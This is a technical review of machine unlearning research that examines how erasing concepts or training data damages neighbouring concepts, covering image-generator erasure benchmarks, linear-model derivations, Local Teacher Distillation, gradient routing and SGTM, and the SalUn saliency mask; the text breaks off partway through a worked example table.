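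Similarity was more useful for identifying the concepts most at risk. For 56 of the 100 scenes erased with SPARE, the most similar scene was among the five most damaged, whereas chance would produce about 5 such cases. When the researchers erased the giant schnauzer with UCE, the four most similar breeds were also the four most damaged. Two of them, the Russian black terrier and the Bouvier des Flandres, lost more of their CLIP score than the giant schnauzer itself. Under MUNBa, the most similar concept was among the most damaged only slightly more often than expected by chance. MUNBa did far more damage overall, and a few of its models produced only noise, so there may have been little pattern left to predict.

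These weak correlations are compatible with the clear decline that Saha and colleagues found near the target. Their objects range from elephants to toasters, while each I-CARE set contains concepts of one kind, so similarity varies less within a set and its correlation with damage is weaker. The I-CARE scores are also noisy because they use only four images per concept. For people and scenes, a programming mistake also made the images before and after erasure start from different random noise, so they would have differed even if erasure had changed nothing.

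Erasing concept A can damage concept B more than erasing B damages A. The I-CARE definition allows for this difference, but all four similarity measures give a pair the same value in either direction, so they can't predict it. Benitez Pereira and colleagues report no direct comparison of the two directions, though they found that more famous people tended to both cause and receive more interference. Bui and colleagues compared both directions for their 25 concepts and found that the damage was asymmetric, probably because some concepts are more fragile than others. The model's images of oboes got worse whichever concept the researchers erased, while concepts that it drew well barely changed when they erased an unrelated one.

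Interference also depends on the retain set, the data the model trains on while it forgets. In a small test, Benitez Pereira and colleagues used SPARE to erase "football field" with three different retain sets. The average CLIP score of four basketball and tennis courts fell by 9.7 points with the standard retain set, by 15.4 with one containing no sports scenes, and by only 0.5 with one containing only sports scenes. With the sports-only set, the football field's own score still fell by 15.2 points, so protecting related concepts didn't prevent forgetting.

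When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" in EraseBench, adding animals such as the tiger and panther to the retain set helped the model draw related animals better, but some distortions remained and cats gradually reappeared. The football result is more encouraging, but it comes from one scene and one method, so it doesn't show that damage to related concepts can generally be avoided.

Related concepts sometimes seem to improve, but this may well be chance. For 2.7% of the erased concepts, Benitez Pereira and colleagues found a statistically significant tendency for concepts more similar to the erased one to gain in CLIP score. If they used the usual 5% threshold, testing one similarity measure would produce this result for about 2.5% of erased concepts even with no real effect, and they tested four measures.

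### What the scores miss

The three benchmarks answer somewhat different questions, because they choose neighbours and score images differently.

| | EraseBench | Saha and colleagues | I-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Suggested by a language model, checked by people | All other objects, ordered by distance from the target | Every other concept in a set of 100 |
| Images per concept | More than 100 | 256 per object, across 64 prompts | 4 |
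| Scores | CLIP recognition, answers to questions about the image, distortion and aesthetic scores, human preferences | CLIP recognition and three question-answering models | CLIP score and four other measures of image quality or change |

All three measure change from the original model, not from a retrained one.

A classifier can recognise an object even when the image is distorted, so EraseBench also scores images with a model trained on human ratings, which gives higher scores to images with fewer visible flaws. After the researchers erased "cat", the score for related animals fell from 87.7 to 72.4 under UCE, 73.5 under MACE and 74.6 under AdvUnlearn. UCE kept similar objects recognisable far more often than the other two, but its images scored no better. Eleven people also compared 50 pairs of images from the original model and the UCE model, and generally preferred the original's for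 overall quality and fewer distortions. Their preference was weaker on how well the image matched the prompt, which is closer to what a classifier measures.

Classifiers also confuse closely related labels. In the EraseBench tests, CLIP recognised only 37% of the original model's "goat" pictures as goats, but 98% of its "Nubian goat" pictures. After the researchers erased "seal" with UCE, the share of recognised seals rose from 53% to 74%. A small change in accuracy for one animal may therefore reflect the classifier's errors more than a change in the image generator. Using several classifiers helps only partly, because they may all test for the same thing. The four that Saha and colleagues used agreed closely, but each tested only whether an object was present.

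Other failures change how a concept looks without removing it. When Benitez Pereira and colleagues replaced the tennis player Lleyton Hewitt with a child, the model also drew some other athletes as children or with childlike features. They suggest checking for such changes, for instance by replacing one dog breed with a cat and then running a cat detector on images of the remaining breeds. After they erased "outdoor velodrome" with UCE, the scenes with the largest pixel changes looked like cartoons but still showed roughly the right subject. A pixel comparison detects this change of style, but it would also penalise a good picture with a different layout.

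Newer erasure methods are still tested narrowly. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes its measure of side effects as the preservation of unrelated concepts. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) tests the removal of Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob, and measures damage to three other concepts: Pikachu, dogs and legislators. It measures this damage with FID, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, so it can't show whether a change comes from missing subjects, distortions or a harmless difference in style.

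The amount of damage measured can depend on which concepts are tested. In the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), the original model drew a recognisable Minnie Mouse in 90% of images. After UCE, ESD, Receler or MACE was used to remove Mickey Mouse, the model drew her recognisably in none. Under UCE, the rate for minions, the yellow cartoon characters, fell only from 90% to 80%, so a test that included minions but not Minnie Mouse would have shown little damage.

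## How a forgetting update reaches neighbouring examples

The image benchmarks showed only a loose link between similarity and damage. For simple models, Dolgova and Stich derive the exact link in a short calculation, covering gradient ascent and random labelling and measuring damage relative to the retrained model.

These models represent each example as a list of numbers, its feature vector x. To score an example, the model multiplies each feature by its weight in θ and adds the results, which gives the inner product ⟨θ, x⟩. The inner product of two feature vectors measures their overlap, and it equals their cosine similarity when both have length 1.

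### Gradient ascent on one example

Suppose a linear regression model must forget one example with features x_f and target y_f. The model's error on it is r_f = ⟨θ, x_f⟩ − y_f, and gradient ascent increases the squared error r_f². Five steps derive the effect on a retained example x_q.

1. The gradient of r_f² is 2r_f·x_f, so a step with learning rate η adds 2ηr_f·x_f to the weights. The weights move only along the direction of x_f.
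2. Each step multiplies the error on the forgotten example by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖², where ‖x_f‖ is the length of x_f. This error therefore grows exponentially.
3. The same step changes the error on the retained example by 2ηr_f⟨x_q, x_f⟩. If the two examples don't overlap, nothing happens to the retained one.
4. After T steps, the error on the retained example has gone from e_q to e_q + a·e_f. Here e_q and e_f are the original model's errors on the two examples, and a = ⟨x_q, x_f⟩ · ((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1)/‖x_f‖².
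5. The squared error is now e_q² + 2a·e_q·e_f + a²·e_f². Dolgova and Stich assume that the targets contain independent random noise with variance σ². With many training examples, the middle term then averages almost to zero and the last term to about a²σ².

The average extra loss is therefore about a²σ². Since a is proportional to the inner product, the extra loss grows with the square of the inner product. The result is nearly the same when the comparison is with the retrained model instead of the original, because deleting one example out of n changes the expected loss on x_q by only about 1/n².

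For example, with vectors of length 1, a learning rate of 0.05 and ten steps, the error on the forgotten example grows 2.59-fold. The loss rises by about 2.06σ² on a neighbour with similarity 0.9 and by about 0.025σ² on a distant example with similarity 0.1, a ratio of 0.9² to 0.1², or 81 to 1. More steps raise both numbers but leave the ratio the same, so stopping early reduces the damage without spreading it more evenly.

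The predictions themselves shift in a ratio of only 9 to 1, which squaring turns into 81 to 1, so how local the damage looks depends partly on whether the measure squares the shift. The horse-and-donkey model is an example of the unsquared shift. The two pictures share one of their two features, which gives a similarity of 0.5, and gradient ascent lowered the horse's score by 5 points and the donkey's by 2.5.

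The formula also describes an average over the noise, so a particular retained example can improve if its original error has the opposite sign to the shift. Dolgova and Stich checked the average in simulations with 5,000 training examples and ten features, repeated 100 times, and the extra loss rose with alignment as predicted.

### Random labels on several examples

For random labelling, Dolgova and Stich use logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, so that a score of 0 becomes 50%. At every step, the method assigns each forgotten example a label by coin flip.

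The gradient from each forgotten example is a multiple of that example's feature vector. Apart from weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly, every update is therefore a sum of multiples of these vectors. The set of all such sums is called their span. These updates can change the model's output on a retained example only through the part of its feature vector that lies in the span, called its projection.

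Without weight decay, the result is exact. If the scores of the m forgotten examples change by Δ₁, …, Δ_m, the retained example's score changes by

α₁Δ₁ + … + α_mΔ_m,

where the coefficients α rebuild its projection from the forgotten vectors. The proof assumes at least as many features as examples, and that the original and retrained models give retained examples the same scores. The change from the original model is then also the gap to the retrained one.

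Suppose the forgotten vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a retained example is (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). Its similarity to each is 0.6, but its projection onto their span has length 0.85. If both forgotten scores fall by 5, the retained score falls by 0.6 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 6, more than either forgotten score. If one forgotten score rises by 5 and the other falls by 5, the retained score doesn't change. The projection limits the possible damage to an example, but the actual damage also depends on how the forgotten scores move together. Similarity to any single forgotten example can therefore predict the damage poorly when the forget set is large.

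Running the method longer doesn't bring the result closer to retraining. The coin flips average to one half, so training pushes the forgotten scores towards 0. With weight decay, all the weights eventually shrink to zero, and the model assigns 50% to everything.

### What training on retained data repairs

Most practical methods also train on the retain set. Dolgova and Stich prove that in the same logistic setting, this removes the gap on every retained example if the method uses the whole retain set, runs to convergence and has almost no weight decay. The model can still be wrong on new examples near the forgotten ones.

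A case with two features shows why. Suppose the only retained example is (1, 0), with a score of 5, and the forgotten example is (0.8, 0.6). The retrained model uses the smallest weights that fit, (5, 0), so it gives the forgotten example a score of 4. Random labels push that score to 0 instead. Keeping the retained example's score at 5 then requires weights of (5, −6.67).

| Example | Features | Retrained model | Random labels plus retained data |
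|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | (1, 0) | 5.0 (99%) | 5.0 (99%) |
| New, halfway between | (0.9, 0.3) | 4.5 (99%) | 2.5 (92%) |
| New, near the forgotten one | (0.84, 0.48) | 4.2 (99%) | 1.0 (73%) |
| Forgotten | (0.8, 0.6) | 4.0 (98%) | 0.0 (50%) |

The retained example fixes the first weight but does not constrain the second, so the false target for the forgotten example determines it. Part of the resulting error carries over to the prediction for any new example that uses the second feature. If the target for the forgotten example had been 4, the two models would have made the same predictions for every input.

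Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive a related result for gradient difference. For linear regression with one forgotten example, the gap to the retrained model at any point x is

(ρ/n) · k(x, x_f) · e / (1 − (ρ/n) · k(x_f, x_f)),

where ρ is the weight on the forget loss, n is the number of training examples and e is the retrained model's error on the forgotten example. The formula holds as long as the denominator is positive. The function k is an inner product that gives less weight to directions in which the retained data vary a lot. If they vary a hundred times as much in one direction as in another, overlap in the first counts about a hundredth as much.

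Retained data thus protect neighbours in the directions they cover well. This fits the football-field test by Benitez Pereira and colleagues, where a retain set of sports scenes almost eliminated the damage to basketball and tennis courts. Under the formula, any positive ρ also moves the model away from the retrained one, unless the retrained model already predicts the forgotten example perfectly.

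### Wrong targets and a local teacher

Dolgova and Stich call the underlying problem target mismatch, in which the method trains the model to give answers on forgotten examples that the retrained model wouldn't give. The error then spreads to neighbouring examples through shared features.

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows that low accuracy on the forget set, a usual target for unlearning, can be the wrong one. If the forget set is chosen at random, the retrained model's accuracy on it should be close to its test accuracy, because it has seen neither set of examples. With 1,000 forgotten examples, the chance that the two accuracies differ by five points or more is at most about 1.3%. A method that drives accuracy on the forget set far below test accuracy therefore moves the model away from the retrained one. The paper also shows that in logistic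 regression with correlated forget and retain sets, combining ascent and descent can lead to a solution on the opposite side of the original model from the retrained one, in which case leaving the original model unchanged would be better.

The ideal target for a forgotten example is the retrained model's prediction, which is normally unavailable. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) approximates it by estimating how much each training example contributes to a prediction and subtracting the contributions of the forget set. Dolgova and Stich propose a different approximation, Local Teacher Distillation.

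1. Run all training images through the original model and take the activations just before its final layer as their feature vectors.
2. Average the vectors of the forget set, and select the retained images most similar to this average. The main experiments use 1,000.
3. Train a small new network, the teacher, on only these images with their true labels.
4. Have the teacher predict class probabilities for each forgotten image. Keep the three largest and rescale them to sum to 1.
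5. Train the original model on the retain set with true labels and on the forget set with the teacher's probabilities.

The teacher is trained without the forgotten images or their labels. The same geometry explains the choice of nearby images. In the simplest case, with one forgotten example and one supporting example, an upper bound on the remaining gap shrinks as the two examples become more similar.

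Dolgova and Stich choose how many images to include in the support set without using a retrained model. They apply one step of gradient ascent to a copy of the original model, find the retained images that lose the most accuracy, and check how similar those images are to the forget set. They then choose a support set that covers that neighbourhood.

### Tests on digits and photographs

The first experiment uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Dolgova and Stich used all the nines as the forget set and trained only on them, with either 120 steps of gradient ascent or 300 steps of random labelling. They averaged the results over ten repetitions. The closer a remaining digit was to the nines in the model's representation, the more accuracy it lost relative to retraining. With only nine remaining classes, the experiment illustrates the effect but gives little evidence about the exact shape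 of the relationship.

The main experiment uses CIFAR-100, which has 500 small training photographs in each of 100 classes. The researchers deleted half of the couch photographs from the training data of ResNet-56, an image classifier, and averaged the results over five runs. The retrained model can still recognise couches because the other 250 photographs remain. It recognises 47% of the deleted couch photographs, so an unlearning method should match that figure.

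The table gives accuracy in percent. Fine-tuning trains only on the retain set. Influence unlearning uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how deleting the data would have changed the weights. SalUn restricts the update with a saliency mask, and AMUN trains on slightly altered forget images that the model misclassifies.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
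|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Random labelling | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.1 | 95.2 | 79.0 | 58.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| SalUn | 94.3 | 81.2 | 67.2 | 43.0 |
| AMUN | 94.3 | 87.0 | 67.4 | 54.4 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

Influence unlearning barely lowers accuracy on the retain set as a whole, but it lowers accuracy on the retained couches by 25 points. Gradient ascent lowers accuracy on those couches by 33 points, or about 80 images. It also misclassifies more than 500 additional retained images from other classes, so the damage is concentrated near the forget set but extends well beyond the couch class.

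When images were grouped by similarity to the deleted couches, the gap between the unlearned and retrained models was largest in the most similar groups, for both retained and test images. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) and *GONE* (2026) report the same pattern in language models. These are correlations, and testing whether shared structure causes the damage requires models trained to have less shared structure.

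Local Teacher Distillation matches the retrained model best on retained and deleted couch images. It took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining and 154 for random labelling. On new couch images, however, it scores 6.6 points below the retrained model, while random labelling scores almost the same as retraining. A single class has only 100 test images and the results varied by several points between runs, but the pattern also appears in five other classes (apple, hamster, oak tree, road and shark).

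Across all six classes, Local Teacher Distillation came closest to the retrained model's accuracy on retained images of the affected class, with gaps between 0.9 and 3.9 points. On new images of that class, its accuracy was always below the retrained model's, by 8 points on average. The average gap was about 5 points for random labelling and 2 for AMUN. In every class, models treated with those two methods also recognised the deleted images more often than the retrained model did, and this incomplete forgetting probably helped their accuracy on new images. Still, according to the theory, the remaining problem lies in new examples near the deleted ones, where the proposed remedy shows no clear advantage.

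Comparing different teachers tests the theory more directly. Dolgova and Stich changed only the teacher, training it on random retained images instead of the nearest ones. This teacher recognised almost none of the deleted couches, so its targets were far from those of the retrained model. Accuracy on retained couches was almost unchanged, at 97.6% compared with 97.4%, but accuracy fell from 43.0% to 37.6% on new couches and from 53.4% to 20.0% on deleted couches. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since training on the retain set restores accuracy on retained images whatever the targets are, while the targets affect accuracy on other images. The difference on new couches is weak evidence because it is about the size of the variation between runs.

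The teacher also needs to learn its own features from images. When the researchers trained it on the original model's features instead, it recognised 98.5% of the deleted couches, because those features already reflected the deleted data. Copying the labels of nearby retained images without training a teacher also worked less well. With 1,000 neighbours, the unlearned model recognised 67% of the deleted couches.

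Deleting 90% of the couch examples was harder. Accuracy on the remaining 50 was 98.8% after retraining, 75.6% after Local Teacher Distillation and 17.6% after influence unlearning. Yet the two unlearning methods had nearly the same standard summary scores, 2.7 and 2.9 points. This score averages the gap to the retrained model over four overall measures.

The researchers also tested a small vision transformer, a different kind of network, on photographs of house numbers. After they deleted 90% of the nines, accuracy on the remaining nines was 93% with Local Teacher Distillation, 70% with AMUN and 36% with random labelling, compared with 100% for the retrained model. Each of these forget sets comes from a single class, which one average vector can reasonably summarise. A more varied forget set may need several teachers.

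### What fixed features leave out

The proofs treat each example's feature vector as fixed, so unlearning and retraining can change only the weights applied to it. A deep network also learns the features. The CIFAR-100 experiments partly address this gap by measuring similarity with the features just before the final layer, where the network works like a logistic model. They show that the predicted pattern still appears when all layers can change, but not that the formulas correctly predict the amount of damage.

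Zhao and colleagues extend their formula to neural networks by using the gradient of an example's output with respect to the weights as the example's feature vector. They tested it on a small MNIST network and on a classifier trained on fixed CIFAR-10 features. For gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, predicted and actual gaps on retained examples had correlations between 0.72 and 0.97.

These tests favoured the formula because the researchers started from the retrained model and moved only a short distance from it. Real unlearning starts from the original model, which can lead to a different solution where the formula's prediction fails. The prediction also failed for gradient ascent without a retain loss, which ended far from the retrained model.

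On a one-billion-parameter language model, a rougher version of the formula ranked retained TOFU answers by how much they would change, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49. This was better than chance but no better than simpler indicators such as the size of each answer's gradient.

Retraining can also produce features the original model never had. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove this with a small example. One input, the shortcut, always agrees with the label. The product of two other inputs agrees with the label in the retain set and contradicts it in a small forget set. They scale the inputs to make agreement and contradiction cancel out in the full data, so the original model learns only the shortcut.

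Deleting the forget set makes the product useful, and the retrained model comes to rely on it almost entirely, however small the forget set is. Random labelling doesn't reproduce this change, even when combined with training on the retain set. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the shortcut ends up about 50 times as strong as the product, which should have replaced it. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance, but it can take nearly as long as retraining.

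Dolgova and colleagues found related differences in a vision transformer after deleting 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. They froze each model's features and trained a new final layer to classify flowers from another dataset. Accuracy was 90.3% for the model retrained without the deleted classes, 85.5% for Local Teacher Distillation and 75.5% for random labelling. Models that lacked more of the retrained model's features generally did worse.

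Adding the missing features closed most of the gap for SalUn, which scored 80.4%, but adding random features did not. This kind of damage can reach examples far from the forget set, because a missing feature can affect any example that depends on it.

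## Models trained to keep concepts apart

To test directly whether shared structure causes collateral damage, researchers need models that differ in how much structure two topics share, while the training data and unlearning method stay the same. They can train such models with gradient routing, which steers what a network learns about a chosen topic into weights reserved for it. Deleting those weights is also an unlearning method, although the developer has to choose the topic before training.

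### Gradient routing

Each step of ordinary training has two passes. The forward pass computes a prediction, and the backward pass works back from the error to find the gradient for each weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the forward pass alone and multiply gradients in the backward pass by a mask that depends on the example. If a unit v feeds into later units u, its routed gradient is the sum over u of

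α(v,u) · (routed gradient at u) · ∂u/∂v.

Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the learning signal along that connection for that example, and values in between weaken it.

The horse-and-donkey model shows the intended effect. Suppose the horse picture may update only the horse weight h, while the donkey picture updates s and d as usual. Training then ends at s = 4, h = 4, d = 4, and both pictures score 8. Setting h to zero lowers the horse to 4 and leaves the donkey at 8, the same scores as in the model retrained without the horse picture. But even before any deletion, routing leaves the donkey below the 9 it scored under ordinary training, because the horse picture no longer helps to train the shared weight s.

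Cloud and colleagues first tested unlearning on a small language model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests. They added 64 units to each of five layers, routed words typical of the forest stories to those units, and deleted the units after training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method removed more of the topic than retraining without the labelled stories did. It also made the model worse at the other stories, and this damage increased as they routed more data.

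They then routed 20 words, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to reserved units in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting the units raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts from the WMDP forget set and by 1.94 on general web text, so the edit initially did more harm to the knowledge the model was meant to keep. The researchers repaired the model with a little training on web text, then trained it on two of the biology texts to see whether the deleted knowledge would return. After that, the increase in loss was 0.18 on the biology texts and 0.03 on web text. They didn't test ordinary biology separately, so these figures don't show how the edit affected neighbouring topics.

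### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) and used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Each of the model's 16 blocks has 32 attention heads, which move information between words, and 4,096 units that process each word separately. The researchers reserved 1 head and 64 units in each block for biology. Training treated three kinds of text differently.

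| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Normal | Gradients of all other weights set to zero | Reserved only |
| Labelled as not biology | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | All others |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | All |

The researchers put only a tenth of the non-biology text into the second group and treated the rest as unlabelled. The second group trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so that deleting them later does less general harm. After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

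The original form of gradient routing masks the gradients of activations, while SGTM masks the gradients of weights. Masking activation gradients cuts off part of the signal to earlier layers and still lets biology text update some weights outside the reserved set. On the Wikipedia task, the original form produced a model with losses similar to those of a model trained without the biology articles and stopped 20% of the way through training.

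### Why unlabelled material settles in the reserved weights

Unlabelled text updates every weight, so knowledge of biology from an unlabelled article could spread through the whole network. Cloud and colleagues propose that an effect they call absorption limits this. Labelled examples first build features for the topic in the reserved weights. Those features are also active on unlabelled biology passages and help predict them, which reduces the remaining error and leaves a weaker signal for the other weights to learn the same thing. This explanation requires the reserved weights to help process unlabelled text. An alternative design that switched off the module for forest stories when processing unlabelled stories did not show the effect.

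Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens (words or parts of words), unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same English text and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the remaining weights. Leakage fell as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

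The gradients only partly fit the explanation. With all masks turned off, Spanish text produced much larger updates to the reserved weights than English text did. But in the other weights, the two languages produced updates of similar size, which seems hard to reconcile with so little leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

Absorption may also draw in neighbouring concepts. Cloud and colleagues trained another model with the word "California" routed to a single dimension of its activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Absorption is useful when the labels miss part of the topic, but a developer who wants to remove California and keep Oregon could lose both.

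### What deleting biology costs related topics

In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two ways of filtering the training data. The weak filter removed articles that a classifier labelled as biology, about 3.7% of the text. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. The researchers converted each model's loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less training compute.

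| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative values arise because the filtered models trained for the same number of steps, and so spent more of them on general topics.

SGTM removed the most biology. It preserved related topics better than the strict filter but much less well than the weak filter. The weak filter is the closest thing here to a retrained model, so most of the 38% is damage beyond what leaving out the biology articles would cause. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM learned less of the biology in medical and chemical articles, which someone removing biology would want. A model's loss on a medical article rises whether it is missing biology or medicine, so the figure probably mixes the intended effect with collateral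 damage.

The removal was hard to reverse. When the researchers trained the models on biology again, the SGTM model took 350 steps to reach the ordinary model's biology loss, as did the model trained with the strict filter, while a model unlearned with RMU took 50. But they measured only how well the models predict text, because models this small can't answer hazardous-knowledge questions well enough for a useful test.

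### An experiment that changes only the model

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, instead used SGTM to train models with different degrees of entanglement. They kept the reserved weights in place and applied standard unlearning methods to each model. Earlier studies of entanglement had varied the data or the unlearning method but not the model. Controlled experiments had already tested whether the location of knowledge matters. *LACUNA* (2026) uses a technique similar to SGTM to place knowledge in chosen weights.

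Wybitul and colleagues trained six models of the same size as in the SGTM study, with the same Wikipedia data and reserved weights. Each model had ordinary training first, then SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its training steps. Scattering the SGTM steps at random would have separated biology strongly even at low percentages, because of absorption.

To check the separation, the researchers averaged each test passage's final-layer activations into one vector and compared the vectors for different topics. They used three measures, one of which compares the spread within each topic to the distance between topics. On all three, biology moved further from general text as the share of SGTM steps grew, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. Biology also moved away from medicine, chemistry and earth science, but about two-thirds as much.

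They then made every model unlearn biology with each of three methods:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) is a form of gradient difference that concentrates on the biology tokens the model predicts most confidently.
- Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains on general text while pushing the weights away from their original values. It uses no biology text, and it is close to the opposite of keeping the edit small.
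- RMU redirects the activations for biology text and preserves those for general text.

None of the methods trained on medicine, chemistry or earth science, so nothing protected those topics directly. For each model and method, the researchers tried four to six settings with five random seeds each and drew a trade-off curve. They measured forgetting and retention as changes from each model's own loss before unlearning.

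The table compares the models when biology loss has risen by 0.4, meaning that the (geometric) average probability of the correct next token has fallen by about a third. It gives the ratio of the ordinary model's increase in loss on retained text to that of the most separated models.

| Method | General text | Medicine, chemistry, earth science |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 | About 4 |
| WDR | About 1.3, with overlapping error ranges | Same direction, with overlapping error ranges |
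| RMU | About 4 | No clear order |

WGA gives the clearest result. The models fall into two groups, with less damage in the three trained with at least 60% SGTM steps than in the other three, and the same grouping appears on the related topics. With WDR, the average damage follows the expected order, but the differences are small. This may be because WDR never targets biology text, so the separation has less opportunity to help.

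RMU's fourfold difference is a ratio between very small numbers, since it damaged performance on general text only about a hundredth as much as WDR did. The model with 20% SGTM steps also did about as well as the most separated ones, which doesn't fit the trend. On related topics, the curves largely overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues think the damage was too small to reveal an order, if there is one. The evidence that entanglement worsens damage to *neighbouring* topics therefore comes mainly from WGA.

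### What else could explain the difference

All six models had the same forget set, retain set and unlearning settings, so the advantage can't come from an easier forget set or a gentler algorithm. The unlearning methods also received no information about which weights SGTM had reserved. This improves on earlier evidence, which could only show that damage and overlap tend to occur together.

But the training procedure may change more than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. The most obvious other change is in where the knowledge is stored, because SGTM separates biology from other topics by concentrating it in a small set of weights. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether unlearning does less damage because the representations overlap less or because the knowledge is in fewer places.

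The models may also start with different amounts of biology knowledge. Shilov and colleagues found that their fully masked model was already poor at biology before deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%. If the same is true here, raising every model's biology loss by 0.4 may not remove the same amount of knowledge from each, and some of the apparent advantage could come from having less to remove.

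Each level of SGTM also has only one model, so the five seeds capture random variation in unlearning but not in the original training. Since the models fall into two groups, the experiment is closer to a comparison of two conditions than to a measurement at six levels. Entanglement is still the most natural explanation, because it predicts the direction of the effect for all three methods and agrees with the formulas for simple models, but the size of its contribution is much less certain.

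### Choosing the topic before training

A developer who had trained a model with SGTM could delete the biology weights, so the experiment tests a theory more than it provides a method for unlearning. The technique also removes only the topic that the models learned to isolate. A developer who later wanted to remove chemistry would have to train a new model, and the technique can't help with existing models.

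In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a removable module for each of four topics: virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching the modules on or off gives 16 versions of one model. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as leaving its topic out of the training data. The retention scores cover general text and the other three topics, so they don't show separately whether removing virology weakens ordinary biology.

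The modules also work when some labels are missing. When half the training data had no labels, the model with its module removed predicted the removed topic as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Data filtering was less effective, with an equivalent figure of 85%. However, the researchers removed the labels at random, and Roland and colleagues list the effect of less random labelling errors as an open question. A real classifier is likely to make most of its mistakes on borderline passages, which are also where neighbouring topics overlap.

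In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) leave part of the choice of what to unlearn until after training. In each layer of their one-billion-parameter model, each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles activates 500 units that every article uses, along with its own selection of 100 units from a pool of 8,000. Facts that appear in many articles tend to be stored in the common units, and facts from a single article in that article's selection. After training, a developer can disable any article's selection.

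Doing this removed facts found only in that article and preserved facts it shared with related articles, much as retraining without the article did. When gradient ascent and NPO were used to remove an article, they damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. But the developer still has to decide in advance what can be removed as a unit. A hazardous fact that appears in many articles would probably survive the removal of any one of them, and Ghosal and colleagues describe removal requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem.

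Some topics may be impossible to separate cleanly, even when developers know before training which ones they want to separate. Cloud and colleagues say that removing a capability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing could make the trade-off more efficient. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves a lower bound on such damage for image generators. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* raises the same concern about the module method, which the company has not applied to any of its Claude models.

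## Choosing which weights to change by their gradients

Most developers have to edit a model whose training did not keep topics apart. They can still look for the weights that matter most to the forget set and freeze the others. SalUn, which Fan and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with a gradient-based saliency mask. The idea comes from image recognition, where saliency maps mark the pixels that most affect a classifier's output.

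### How SalUn builds and uses the mask

SalUn has four steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the forget set, using the original model's weights. For a classifier, this loss is the average of −log p for the true class. For an image generator, it is the squared error of the predicted noise.
2. Take the absolute value of the gradient for each weight, and set a threshold γ at the median of these values.
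3. Give weight i a mask value mᵢ of 1 if its absolute gradient is at least γ, and 0 otherwise.
4. Run an unlearning method, but multiply the update to each weight by mᵢ. Weights with a mask value of 0 keep their original values throughout.

The mask can be added to any method that updates weights by gradients. Fan and colleagues got their best results with random labelling plus training on the retain set. For a classifier, SalUn minimises

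(average of −log p(ỹ) over F) + α · (average of −log p(y) over R),

where ỹ is a random wrong label, y is the true label and α sets the weight of the retain loss. For an image generator that must forget airplanes, it minimises

‖ε′(airplane) − ε′(bird)‖² + β · (ordinary training loss on R),

where ε′ is the edited model's noise prediction for a noisy picture of an airplane, and "bird" stands for any other concept. The model learns to treat the prompt "airplane" as if it named something else. The mask applies to both terms of each loss, so a frozen weight can't help to repair damage to retained data either.

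### A mask on six weights

A larger version of the horse-and-donkey model shows which weights this rule selects. Weights s₁ and s₂ are for features that both animals share, h₁ and h₂ for features of horses only, and d₁ and d₂ for features of donkeys only. The table gives the horse picture's feature values. The model's score for this picture is 3 below the target, so the gradient of the squared error with respect to each weight is 2 × (−3) × the feature value.

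| Weight | Feature value in the horse picture | Absolute gradient | Mask | Change in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1 | −0.60 |
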